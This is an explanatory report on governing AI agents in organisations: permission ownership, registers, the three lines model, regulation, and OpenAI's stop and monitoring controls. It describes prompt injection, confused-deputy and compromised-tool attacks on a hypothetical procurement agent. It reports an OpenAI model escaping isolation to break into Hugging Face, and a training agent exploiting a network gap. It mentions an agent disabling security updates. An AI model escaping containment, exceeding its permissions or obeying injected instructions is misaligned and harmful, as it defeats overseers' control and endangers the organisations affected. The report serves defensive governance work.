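# Governing AI agents in organisations: who owns their permissions, how threats are modelled, and what external audits show

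## What an agent's permissions are and why someone must own them

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. The model is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. In an agent, unlike a chatbot, some of that text triggers other software, which might make a payment or change a file. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe two kinds of agent that dominated among the companies they consulted. One kind helps staff with coding, research or scheduling. The other deals with people outside the organisation and does narrow, high-volume jobs, such as extracting data from submitted documents or answering customers' queries from a handbook.

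A permission is a right to perform a given action on a given system or set of data, such as reading supplier contracts or approving payments in the accounting system. An agent needs permissions to be useful, but each one also creates a risk. Organisations that use agents therefore have to decide who is responsible for those permissions, work out what could happen if an agent misuses them, and find a way to check that they got both right.

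### How an agent acts

Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. The model does the planning. Software around it, which they call the harness, turns the model's output into actions and the results back into input. A further layer, the scaffold, connects the model to tools, data and memory.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The harness passes the request to the model, along with a list of available tools and any relevant notes the agent has stored from earlier work. The model outputs a request to open the invoice, and the harness fetches the document and adds its text to the model's next input. The model then outputs a request to pay, with an amount and an account number. The harness sends this to the accounting system with a credential (a secret key or token that proves who is making the request). The accounting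 system checks the credential and either pays or refuses. The result goes back to the model, and the loop repeats until the task is finished.

The permission takes effect when the accounting system checks the credential. That system receives no information about the model's reasons. If someone has told the model to pay only invoices that match an order, the model may not comply, and the accounting system will still make any payment the credential allows. Only the rights behind the credential limit which payments the model can make.

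In their research survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish the tools an agent can call from the actions it is allowed to take. An approval is narrower than a standing permission because it is a person's explicit confirmation of one sensitive operation. A permission at one step does not carry over to the next, so the right to read a document need not include the right to send it to anybody.

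### How a permission reaches an agent

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it work through an employee's login. The agent can then do whatever the employee can, which is usually far more than its task requires. Other systems also cannot distinguish the agent from the employee. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, points out that logs often record an agent's request on a user's behalf exactly as they would the user's own. An investigator checking a mistaken payment in such a log cannot tell whether a person or software made it.

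A second route is a service account, which belongs to a program and is often shared by several. Most organisations handle their non-human accounts this way, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and the habits that come with it are poor. Developers create long-lived credentials, embed them in configuration files and attach standing permissions that nobody reviews. The same work cites surveys by CyberArk, which sells identity-security products, showing that a typical enterprise has several dozen machine identities for every human one. Sharing an account also makes it harder to stop one misbehaving agent, because shutting off the account stops every other program that depends on it.

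The third route gives the agent its own identity, with an account and credentials separate from those of any person or other agent. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for authorising agents, makes this its first requirement. Under the proposal, systems check every action against both the agent's identity and its delegated authority, meaning the rights it exercises for a particular person or another agent.

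*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as the intersection of the sets of rights held along the chain of delegation, excluding any that have expired. If an employee may read contracts and approve payments, and an agent may read contracts and send email, the agent may only read contracts when acting for that employee. If it delegates part of the job to a second agent, that agent can receive at most the same right. A credential can record the delegation in separate fields for the user and the agent, so that the log shows who authorised an action and which agent performed it.

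Giving an agent its own identity does not narrow its permissions, however, and the technology is unfinished. South found no popular protocol for an agent that serves a group of people with different rights, and little compatibility between the identity systems that vendors sell. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) were still asking industry in February how to tell agents from humans and how to tie an agent's identity to a person's. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) had published a summary of the replies by November 2026 and was still inviting comments, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

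### Why the usual controls fit badly

With conventional software, programmers write the steps in advance. A reviewer can read the code, list the systems it calls, and grant access to only those systems. The code will make the same calls next month unless somebody changes it.

An agent picks its own sequence of actions, often after the organisation has granted the permissions. Zhou and Zhang use the example of an assistant that must prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service. Both methods produce the report, but the second discloses the records to another party, which the person who asked for the report never chose. Tallam identifies a related weakness in existing access systems, which check one request at a time. If an agent is allowed to read a confidential file and later send a message outside the company, the system approves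 both requests, even though together they can amount to a leak.

The same request can also produce different actions on different occasions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance issued in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, attributes this to randomness in the model's output, differences in the rest of its input, and changes in its surroundings. A successful test is therefore weaker evidence about the next run than it would be for a payroll program.

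An agent's model receives both instructions and documents as text through the same channel, and can mistake one for the other. In a prompt injection, instructions are hidden in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. For example, a phishing email may contain text that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Zhou and Zhang argue that such content may influence a decision but must never authorise anything. An agent can take a recipient's address from a trusted directory, but it must not treat a retrieved document as approval to send the file to someone new. Tallam uses permissions for the same purpose, aiming to block the action an injection calls for without having to recognise the injection.

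How much of this is new is debatable. The six agencies want organisations to deal with agents within their existing cyber security frameworks. In a post about the comments on its concept paper, NIST described many of the difficulties as ones that identity management has faced for decades. South considers existing authorisation standards adequate when an agent works within one organisation's systems while its user is present, but finds gaps when agents work unattended for long periods or across organisations. These views are compatible. Poor management of service accounts is an old problem that any organisation could fix today, but fixing it will not solve the harder problem of granting permissions for a plan that does not yet exist.

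### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the permissions its task needs. A calendar agent, for example, should see only the meetings of the person who asked. The rule is much older than AI agents. Tallam traces it to Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's classic list of security principles, written for systems of users, processes and files.

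Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because the agent chooses how to do its task, and one plan may need more permissions than another. Booth and colleagues ask industry, as an open question, how to establish least privilege when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". An organisation can grant broad permissions in advance, which violates least privilege. It can also make the agent ask each time, but South warns that users will then face thousands of requests and approve them by reflex.

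A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer rights induces to use its rights on their behalf. In an example from the six agencies, a user outside the privileged IT group asks a software-update agent to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. The user doesn't need a stolen password, because the system checks the agent's rights but not the user's. Tallam's intersection rule would close this gap. Prompt injection can also create a confused deputy, by letting the author of a hidden instruction use the agent's rights without being a user.

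### The procurement agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case that combines these weaknesses. An organisation sets up an agent to manage procurement approvals and vendor communication autonomously. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, and evaluates those permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents rely on the procurement agent's outputs and accept its actions without checking them.

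An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits all of the agent's excessive privileges. The attacker uses crafted requests to modify contracts and approve payments beyond an ordinary user's permissions, and no alert goes off. Because these actions run under a trusted agent identity, they look legitimate in the audit logs and take longer to detect.

This case is invented, so it cannot show how often such things happen, but it shows how the parts connect. The tool was low-risk only when considered by itself. Once it could reach the agent's permissions, its risk included that of everything the agent could do. A separate agent identity would not have prevented the loss, since the attacker used that identity. Narrower permissions would have reduced it, and an agent that writes to vendors has no obvious need to approve payments. Later sections return to this procurement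 agent and add illustrative figures.

### An owner for every permission

The organisation in the scenario checked the agent's permissions at launch and never again. A second check would have required someone with the duty to make it and the power to remove access. Reid and colleagues argue for such a person by comparing agents with employees. They argue that much of how organisations govern people also applies to agents, including narrow roles, audit trails and the rule that nobody may both initiate and approve an important action. But an agent's mistake can spread faster than a supervisor can step in, and every copy of an agent repeats the same flaw. Dismissal and legal liability, which give employees reasons to be careful, do not deter software. They conclude that for each agent "a responsible party should be identifiable and answerable".

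Managing an agent's permissions usually takes two people. The business owner is the named person who approved the agent's purpose and answers for its results. The technical owner is the named person who can change, limit and revoke its permissions. A head of purchasing may know that the agent no longer needs to amend contracts but be unable to revoke that permission, while the engineer who can revoke it may not know it is no longer needed. The two owners therefore share a permission register, which lists every agent, its owners and its permissions, with the reason and expiry date for each permission.

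### Ways of checking

A threat model is a structured description of what could go wrong in a system, who could cause it, what would be lost, and which controls address it. Threat modelling can begin before the system exists. Red teaming tests a system by attacking it with permission. For the procurement agent, a threat model would cover what would happen if an attacker took over a connected tool, and a red team would test this by taking one over.

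The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, defines internal audit as an independent assurance and advisory service within an organisation's own governance. Internal auditors examine whether governance, risk management and controls work. An external audit is an examination by an outside body, against stated criteria and within a stated scope.

An external audit can result in an attestation or a certification. An attestation is an auditor's formal opinion on whether an organisation's statements about its controls are fair, so it depends on what the organisation chose to state. A certification is an accredited body's statement that a product or management system (an organisation's policies and procedures for handling some risk) met a standard. Certifying a management system is different from testing a particular agent.

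### The three lines

Many organisations use the "three lines" model to divide responsibility for risk. Britain's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms already used a version of it, according to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a history by the risk-software company Protecht. The Institute of Internal Auditors popularised the model internationally in 2013 as the "three lines of defence", and dropped "defence" from the name in 2020.

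The first line consists of the managers and staff who run an activity and own its risks. Second-line roles, such as information security, compliance or risk management, supply expertise, monitor the first line and challenge it. Internal audit, the third line, reports to the board and independently assesses whether the other arrangements work. External auditors, who are outside the three lines, provide additional assurance when a law or regulator expects it or when management or the board asks for it. For a procurement agent, the purchasing department would be in the first line, a security team that questions the agent's permissions in the second, and the internal auditors who later examine both in the third.

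The IIA replaced its earlier paper on the Three Lines Model with a new version on July 8, 2026 (*Statements of Position*). The core structure is the same, and Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, writes that the new version covers accountability, independence and coordination more fully. Protecht's reviewer also found little material change, but objected that a companion statement on risk management lets internal auditors take on work that second-line teams commonly do.

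The lines are not entirely separate. The IIA's earlier paper allowed one person to hold both first-line and second-line roles, and treated the second line as part of management, never fully independent of it. A security team that helps decide what an agent may do is therefore poorly placed to give the board an independent opinion on that decision. Under the same paper, internal auditors do not give assurance on anything they are, or recently were, responsible for. If they had helped approve the procurement agent's permissions, someone else would have to audit those permissions.

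## Where responsibility for agents sits in an organisation

The three lines model separates the managers who own a risk from the people who challenge them and the auditors who check both. It does not settle which manager owns an agent's risk. The procurement agent works for the purchasing department, runs on systems maintained by IT, uses credentials from the identity team and spends money that finance accounts for. The manager of any of these four groups could plausibly own the agent's risk, or assume that another manager does.

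### Whether agents are a separate kind of risk

Large organisations usually sort their risks into domains, such as credit, cyber security and legal compliance. Each domain normally has its own risk register, risk appetite (the amount of risk the board is willing to accept) and place in reports to the board. Some people want organisations to treat AI agents as a separate domain too.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing cyber security frameworks, because AI systems are IT systems that run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the usual attacks. Existing rules on identity, monitoring and incident response apply to them. But the agencies concede that rules written to govern people sometimes work poorly for software that acts on its own.

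Two of their examples show why that concession matters. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require reboots. No attacker is involved, and the agent may have every permission it needs. In the other example, several agents jointly approve a payment that turns out to be wrong. Each worked within a limited scope, so investigators struggle to find the component or design choice that caused the error. A harmful decision that involved no attack and that no single person made fits less obviously into a cyber security framework than a stolen password does.

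Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that companies cannot govern agents by leaving them to the chief information officer. Shariff says organisations have always had gaps between their written rules and what their systems enforce, and employees have quietly used their judgement to cover them. An employee can ask about an outdated rule, but an agent may simply use an outdated permission. This is a good argument for involving several departments but a weaker one for a new risk domain, since departments can share responsibility for a risk without one.

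A separate register is the least convincing part of the case. The agencies already recommend that, within existing security frameworks, staff periodically compare a trusted registry of agents with the agents actually running. A second register could hide the connections between risks. The attack on the procurement agent starts with a compromised tool, then uses an agent's credentials and ends in fraudulent payments. If the security, AI and finance teams each record only their own part, nobody may see the whole sequence.

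Risk appetite is a better reason to treat agents differently. A board's limits on cyber risk usually cover breaches and outages. They are unlikely to specify how much an agent may spend without approval, or how many mistaken payments the board would tolerate in return for faster purchasing. The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that approves payments goes beyond that limit, so somebody senior should have to accept the risk explicitly.

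The board also needs an overview of all the company's agents. Many of them may use the same model, and some rely on each other's outputs, so one fault can cause trouble in several departments at once. If each department reported separately, the board would see several small problems instead of one shared fault.

Most organisations could meet both needs without a new domain by keeping the controls in their existing frameworks, stating a limit on what agents may do unattended, and giving the board one combined report. A separate domain makes more sense for a company that develops its own models or relies on agents for much of its work, although the same engineers would still have to revoke credentials.

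### Four possible owners

The agencies tell organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents in their policies, but leave them to choose the owner. The table shows four common choices in their simplest form, applied to the procurement agent.

| Owner of the risk | Who approves the agent | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Business unit | The head of purchasing | The head of purchasing gives the order, but an engineer must carry it out |
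| Security chief | The security chief | Security staff, by blocking its credentials or network access |
| Identity team | The manager who grants accounts | The same team, by disabling the agent's identity |
| Central AI committee | The committee | Nobody between meetings, unless the committee has delegated the power |

The head of purchasing knows which suppliers matter and what a late payment costs, so they are well placed to judge whether the agent is useful. But purchasing gets most of the benefit of a faster agent, while other departments bear part of the risk. The organisation in the agencies' scenario gave its agent broad access to reduce friction, and a manager under pressure to buy quickly has a strong reason to do the same. Purchasing may also not know which other agents rely on this one.

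Security staff are often on duty at night and have the tools to isolate an agent quickly, but they are less likely to notice a harmful action that looks routine. For example, if an agent pays a genuine supplier twice, both payments use a valid credential and go to a known account. The organisation also loses an independent second-line challenge if the security chief is the owner.

An identity team can disable an agent's credential in minutes, provided the agent has its own. If purchasing runs the agent through an employee's login, the team may not know that the agent exists. Disabling the credential may also not take effect immediately. The agencies describe a customer-support agent that relies on stored approvals when it should check each request afresh. Such a system could keep accepting requests after the team had withdrawn the permission. The team can also confirm that a manager requested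 access for the agent, but it has little basis for questioning purchasing's claim that the agent needs it.

A central committee brings together people from law, security and the business, and can apply the same rules to every department. But it is slow, and because its members share the blame for a bad decision, none of them may feel responsible. It also tends to review the proposal for an agent, but the agent keeps changing after approval. If an engineer connects a new tool in March and the committee next reviews the agent in June, the agent will have had access to the tool for three months without the committee's review.

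Each candidate lacks something important, so it makes more sense to divide the powers than to give them all to one owner. The head of purchasing can be the agent's business owner, within limits that the committee sets and purchasing cannot waive. Security staff can be allowed to stop the agent without asking purchasing first, with the identity team ready to carry out the order.

One person should also be able to stop the procurement agent, but restarting it should take two, because an unnecessary halt delays some invoices while a mistaken approval can lose money for good. This would be a poor rule for an agent whose sudden absence is dangerous, such as one that helps run a power network. The organisation needs a tested fallback before it gives anyone a quick way to switch off that kind of agent.

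### Auditing the people who design agents

Whoever writes an agent's instructions decides in advance how it will handle thousands of cases. Shariff argues that agents therefore shift power within an organisation towards the people who control the agents' objectives and the limits of their permissions. A developer who tells a procurement agent to prefer the fastest supplier over the cheapest redirects the company's spending, perhaps without any authority to make purchases.

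Shariff proposes auditing that control, starting by describing each grant of authority with six elements: who may act, what they may do, what they may do it to, in what context, on what justification, and how far the written rule differs from actual practice. In one example, a treasurer may pay invoices but needs a department head's consent above $500. The payment software might enforce a different limit, or the department head might routinely let a deputy consent. An experienced treasurer would know about these discrepancies and work around them, but an agent would act on whichever version its instructions and permissions contain.

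Shariff would measure the difference between rules and practice by comparing decision logs with the documented rules, mapping who influences whom, and asking staff structured questions. Shariff would also examine who controls an agent's design and permissions. Business, technical and governance staff would each have to confirm the resulting score independently before the organisation could use it, because each group can spot failures that the others would miss.

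Shariff presents this as a research agenda and had planned a pilot but not yet run it, so nobody knows whether the score measures anything reliably. All three groups also work for the organisation they are assessing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an external audit. An auditor could still apply the underlying idea without the score, by asking who changed the procurement agent's instructions in the past year, who authorised each change, and whether the same person did both.

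### What regulators require

Financial regulators in Britain and Australia already require firms to have named individuals who are accountable for what the firm does. Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager at a bank, insurer or other covered firm has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can act against the manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime has no senior role specifically for AI, so responsibility for an agent falls to the manager in charge of the business activity or the technology. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to clarify what assurance it expects from senior managers over harm caused by AI.

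Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension trustees since March 2025. Its "accountable persons" must take reasonable steps to prevent certain failures, and they can lose deferred pay if they do not. Larger firms must give regulators a map showing how responsibilities fit together. For a bank's procurement agent, the map should show whether the technology executive or the purchasing executive is responsible for a bad payment. Such regimes give a firm a strong reason to name someone responsible, but they do not ensure that this person understands the agent or can stop it.

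Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks before deployment, keep humans meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. It spreads responsibility among senior decision-makers, product teams, security staff, users and outside suppliers. This is closer to how companies build agents, but it makes it easier for everyone to blame someone else. A firm could use the British or Australian approach to choose the person who answers for the agent and the Singaporean one to divide the work.

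Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months where it controls them, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

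Ordinary purchasing is not on the list of high-risk uses, so these duties would not normally cover the procurement agent. They would cover an agent that screens job applicants, even if it had far fewer permissions. The law classifies systems by how their use affects people's safety and rights, which can be a poor guide to how much an agent could cost the company that runs it.

### How OpenAI divides responsibility

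OpenAI has described its arrangements in more detail than most companies, largely because those arrangements failed. In July 2026 one of its research models escaped internal isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the controls the company has since adopted.

OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI keeps its most advanced models off the internet because it does not yet trust their training alone to prevent harm. Once staff start using a model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code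 and internal infrastructure, which OpenAI regards as a major change in risk.

Before that change, the company tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions. It also replays recorded work from Codex, its coding assistant, to see how the model would have behaved. Before release, it runs further tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and reviews the alerts from staff use again. It may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence is insufficient.

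OpenAI would like that evidence to be a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching those industries' rigour will be hard. The company was still writing its framework at that point, so a safety case was more a goal than an established test.

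A review can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model that could work on a task for a long time. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. Being able to move the model back a stage was therefore as important as the initial review.

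OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) divides decisions about safeguards among several groups. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. The advisory group resembles the central committee in the table, except that it does not make the final decision. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes court testimony by the board committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee twice "formally requested a delay of models".

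Staff lower down the organisation, who can act at once, have the power to stop a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that pages the safety, security and research teams when monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is sensible because people under time pressure might otherwise let the model continue while they wait for certainty.

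OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system the company built to carry out the halt. The system tracks OpenAI's research workloads and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It runs in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in a particular program. If Control Room fails, the models' output stops too.

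An incident on 20 September shows why a fast switch is not enough on its own. An agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the job for another two and a half hours. It is unclear whether the 30-minute rule applied to that alert. Either way, a 35-second halt could have shortened only the delay after someone decided to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers.

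A company that buys an agent rather than building one could copy several of these arrangements. It could try the procurement agent on old invoices, then let it draft payments for staff to approve, and later let it pay small bills alone, with a review before each step. It could put the halt system in the accounting system, outside the agent's software. It would also have to decide whether payments should stop when the halt system breaks down. OpenAI can accept such a stoppage in research jobs more easily than a company can in payments for wages or urgent medical supplies.

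Legal compliance covers only part of this structure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk processes to released models, but to internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. When it announced the framework, OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond current legal requirements. Much of OpenAI's control over its own agents therefore depends on rules that the company sets and can change itself.

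### Other companies, and the limits of their accounts

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had adequate safeguards, and shared their decision with the board and a separate trust before going ahead. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relied more on internal councils to review plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities. Both policies cover the development or release of powerful models, and neither specifies who should be responsible for an agent that an organisation uses for tasks such as paying invoices.

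In 2023 JPMorgan Chase, a bank that uses AI on a large scale, gave a chief data and analytics officer with a seat on its operating committee responsibility for adopting AI across the firm. This makes it clear which senior executive is responsible. But someone whose job is to spread AI has a reason to approve agents, so somebody else needs the authority to object.

All these accounts show what a company intends and whom it has put in charge, but they cannot establish that its staff follow the rules or feel able to use the powers they have. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, raised this problem in a letter to its oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure which conduct the company allowed. OpenAI said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive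 information and not for raising safety concerns, the Associated Press reported. The letter comes from people with a grievance and does not prove that anyone hesitated to stop a model, but a right to halt a job is of little use if the person holding it expects to be punished for using it.

Companies also control which facts they publish. At OpenAI, any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, but the Safety Advisory Group decides when staff disagree. Outside researchers can also get less access than promised. Chief executive Sam Altman said they would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive.

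Some self-reported evidence deserves more weight than the rest. OpenAI's admission that a job ran for hours after staff began checking an alert is more credible than a general assurance that its monitoring works, because the company had little to gain by revealing it. Kolter's testimony about delayed models is also stronger than a policy statement, because it concerns particular events and he gave it in court. A company that wanted outsiders to trust its structure could publish more evidence of this kind, such as how many agents its reviewers had turned down, how often staff had halted one, and how long each halt took.

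## How permission ownership is assigned and kept current

Naming two owners for a permission establishes who is responsible for it only at the time it is granted. A year later, the agent may have new tools, its original project may have ended, and one of the owners may have changed jobs. To keep ownership current, the organisation needs a record of every permission and a process that requires someone to review each one regularly.

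### The permission register

In *The Integrator Advantage*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) propose a minimum set of controls for smaller companies that use agents, including an agent register, a business owner, a technical owner, a statement of purpose and a way to shut the agent down. The list is sensible, although this is a position paper with no new data. However, a single register entry for each agent is too coarse for managing permissions, because reading a contract and paying an invoice carry different risks, and the agent may need one permission for much longer than the other.

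A permission register therefore has one row for each permission. The table shows three rows for the procurement agent, displayed as columns to fit the page. The figures and dates are illustrative, and a real register would list people's names instead of job titles.

| Field | Read contracts | Email suppliers | Approve payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | procurement-agent-01 | procurement-agent-01 | procurement-agent-01 |
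| Action and system | Open files in the contract repository | Send email from the purchasing mailbox | Approve invoices in the accounting system |
| Limit | Current suppliers only | Addresses in the supplier directory only | $100,000 per invoice, to bank accounts already on file |
| Acts for | Any purchasing employee | Any purchasing employee | The employee who made the request, within that person's own limit |
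| Reason | Compare invoiced prices with agreed prices | Ask about missing or incorrect invoices | Pay invoices that match an order and a delivery |
| Business owner | Head of purchasing | Head of purchasing | Head of purchasing |
| Technical owner | Identity engineer | Identity engineer | Finance systems engineer |
| Granted | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2026 |
| Expires | 30 September 2027 | 31 March 2027 | 31 December 2026 |
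| Review | Every six months | Every three months | Every month |
| How to revoke | Remove the agent from the repository's reader group | Remove its access to the mailbox | Remove its approval role |

Without the limits, "approve invoices" would cover any amount and any bank account. The payment permission expires first because a mistake there costs the most. With the rows side by side, a reviewer can see that the same agent writes to suppliers and pays them, and might decide to split those jobs between two agents.

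No row in the register lets the agent amend contracts, so the contract repository should block any attempt to do so. The register cannot enforce this by itself. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend connecting systems to a trusted registry, so that they deny access to any agent or cryptographic key missing from it.

### From request to revocation

Software can support this routine. For example, Microsoft Entra, a service that companies use to manage accounts and access, gives agents their own accounts through its Agent ID product. According to Microsoft, each agent identity must have a sponsor, who is accountable for the agent's purpose and for deciding whether to keep it. The identity may also have an owner, who handles its settings and credentials. Microsoft's sponsor corresponds to the business owner in the register, and Microsoft's owner to the technical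 owner.

A permission starts with a request that names the action, the system, the limit and the task. In Entra, the request is for an access package, which is a bundle of rights with rules for approval and expiry. According to Microsoft, the sponsor can request a package on the agent's behalf, an administrator can assign it, or the agent can request it itself. Agent requests are convenient when an agent finds partway through a task that it lacks access. But anyone who can manipulate the agent's input may be able to trigger a request, so the approver needs to see which user and task led to it, as well as the agent's explanation.

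The business owner then decides whether the task justifies the risk. Entra sends the request to the approvers the organisation has configured for that package, so the business owner must be one of them. If the business owner made the request, someone else should approve it.

Next, the technical owner turns the approved request into settings, which may not match it. The head of purchasing might approve "pay invoices that match an order", while the only suitable role in the accounting system allows its holder to pay any invoice. The technical owner should then add a restriction or send the request back, and should try a payment just outside what was approved to confirm that the system refuses it. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* notes that permissions assigned directly to an agent, outside an access package, lack controls for expiry, approval and audit.

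Every grant should have an end date. As it approaches, Entra notifies the sponsor, who can request an extension if the organisation's policy allows one. The extension may need fresh approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses that access. This is a good default because forgotten permissions expire instead of lasting for years.

Reviews happen between the grant and the expiry date. A reviewer who sees only a permission's name can do little more than guess whether it is still needed, so before a review of the payment permission, the finance systems engineer could pull the accounting records for the past month. If the largest invoice the agent paid was $18,000, the head of purchasing has little reason to keep the limit at $100,000. If the agent paid nothing, the permission can probably be removed.

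The register has to be updated when owners change jobs. When a sponsor leaves the organisation, Entra automatically transfers sponsorship to that person's manager. This guarantees that somebody is responsible, but the manager may never have heard of the agent. The organisation could set the agent's permissions to expire within 30 days of any transfer unless the new sponsor justifies keeping them. Entra also accepts a group as sponsor, which avoids a gap when one member leaves but makes it less clear who should act. Technical owners are optional in Entra, so an agent may have a sponsor who can switch it off but no designated engineer who can narrow its access.

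An organisation may revoke an agent's permissions after an incident, a failed review or the end of a project. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* describes three ways to block agents. An administrator, owner or sponsor can disable a single agent. An administrator can also block all agents created from the same template, called a blueprint, by disabling that blueprint, or block every agent identity in the organisation. Removing one right, such as the procurement agent's approval role, is less disruptive than any of these, and the register should include instructions for doing so.

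A sponsor can disable an agent but cannot restart it, according to Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation. Only a technical owner or an administrator can restart it, and a single technical owner can do so alone.

### The overlap rule

The procurement agent has a limit of $100,000 in the register because it works for many employees, including managers who are allowed to approve that much. A junior buyer is allowed to approve only up to $5,000. If the agent used its full limit for everyone, the buyer could get a $60,000 invoice approved by asking the agent.

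The overlap rule prevents this by adding the task's limits to Tallam's intersection of rights:

effective rights = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's limits

The symbol ∩ means that an action must fall within all three sets. For amounts of money, the overlap is the smallest limit. If an employee can approve up to $5,000 and the agent up to $100,000, the agent can approve up to $5,000 when it acts for that employee. If the task is to pay one $3,200 invoice, the limit falls to $3,200. For a $12,000 invoice, the agent would have to find an employee with enough authority.

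The agent's limit also applies to users who have more authority than the agent. A finance director who may approve $1 million cannot use the agent to approve more than $100,000, but can still approve larger payments without it.

When an agent acts through a shared service account, the employee's limit no longer applies. Suppose the agent, a reporting tool and the monthly payroll program all use an account called "finance-automation", which can transfer up to $400,000 because payroll needs to. When the buyer asks the agent to pay an invoice, the accounting system receives a request from finance-automation and checks it against the $400,000 limit. It has no record of the buyer, so it cannot apply the buyer's $5,000 limit. The agent's own $100,000 limit no longer applies either, because the account has the rights of whichever program needs the most.

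The rule is reliable only if the accounting system can identify the user, the acting agent and what the task allows.

Agents can share an account for convenience even in products that support separate identities. In Microsoft Foundry, a service for building agents, all unpublished agents in a project use one common identity, and each gets its own when its developer publishes it. If a developer gives the common identity access to real payments during testing, every unpublished agent in the project gets that access.

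The overlap rule is not enough on its own. A buyer could ask the agent to pay ten invoices of $5,000 to the same supplier, and each would pass. A daily cap on each employee's total would catch this. An agent that starts work at night without a request has no user whose limit can apply, so it needs a lower limit of its own for unattended work. The rule also doesn't stop a fraudulent $4,000 invoice that everyone involved has the authority to pay.

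### When one agent delegates to another

Suppose the procurement agent passes the buyer's $3,200 invoice to a separate payment agent, which is allowed to approve up to $20,000. The payment agent's rights now also count in working out the overlap, but the limit is still $3,200.

This works only if the request includes the earlier limits. If the payment agent presents only its own credential, the accounting system will apply the $20,000 limit regardless of the buyer's authority. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore want organisations to let agents delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry timer and a record of the whole chain of grants.

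Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, adds that somebody must be able to revoke the authority at any point in the chain. One example in the paper shows why following the chain takes more than comparing limits:

1. An analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could change a company's valuation.
2. A coordinating agent divides the job into searches for financial records, legal documents and a review committee's memo.
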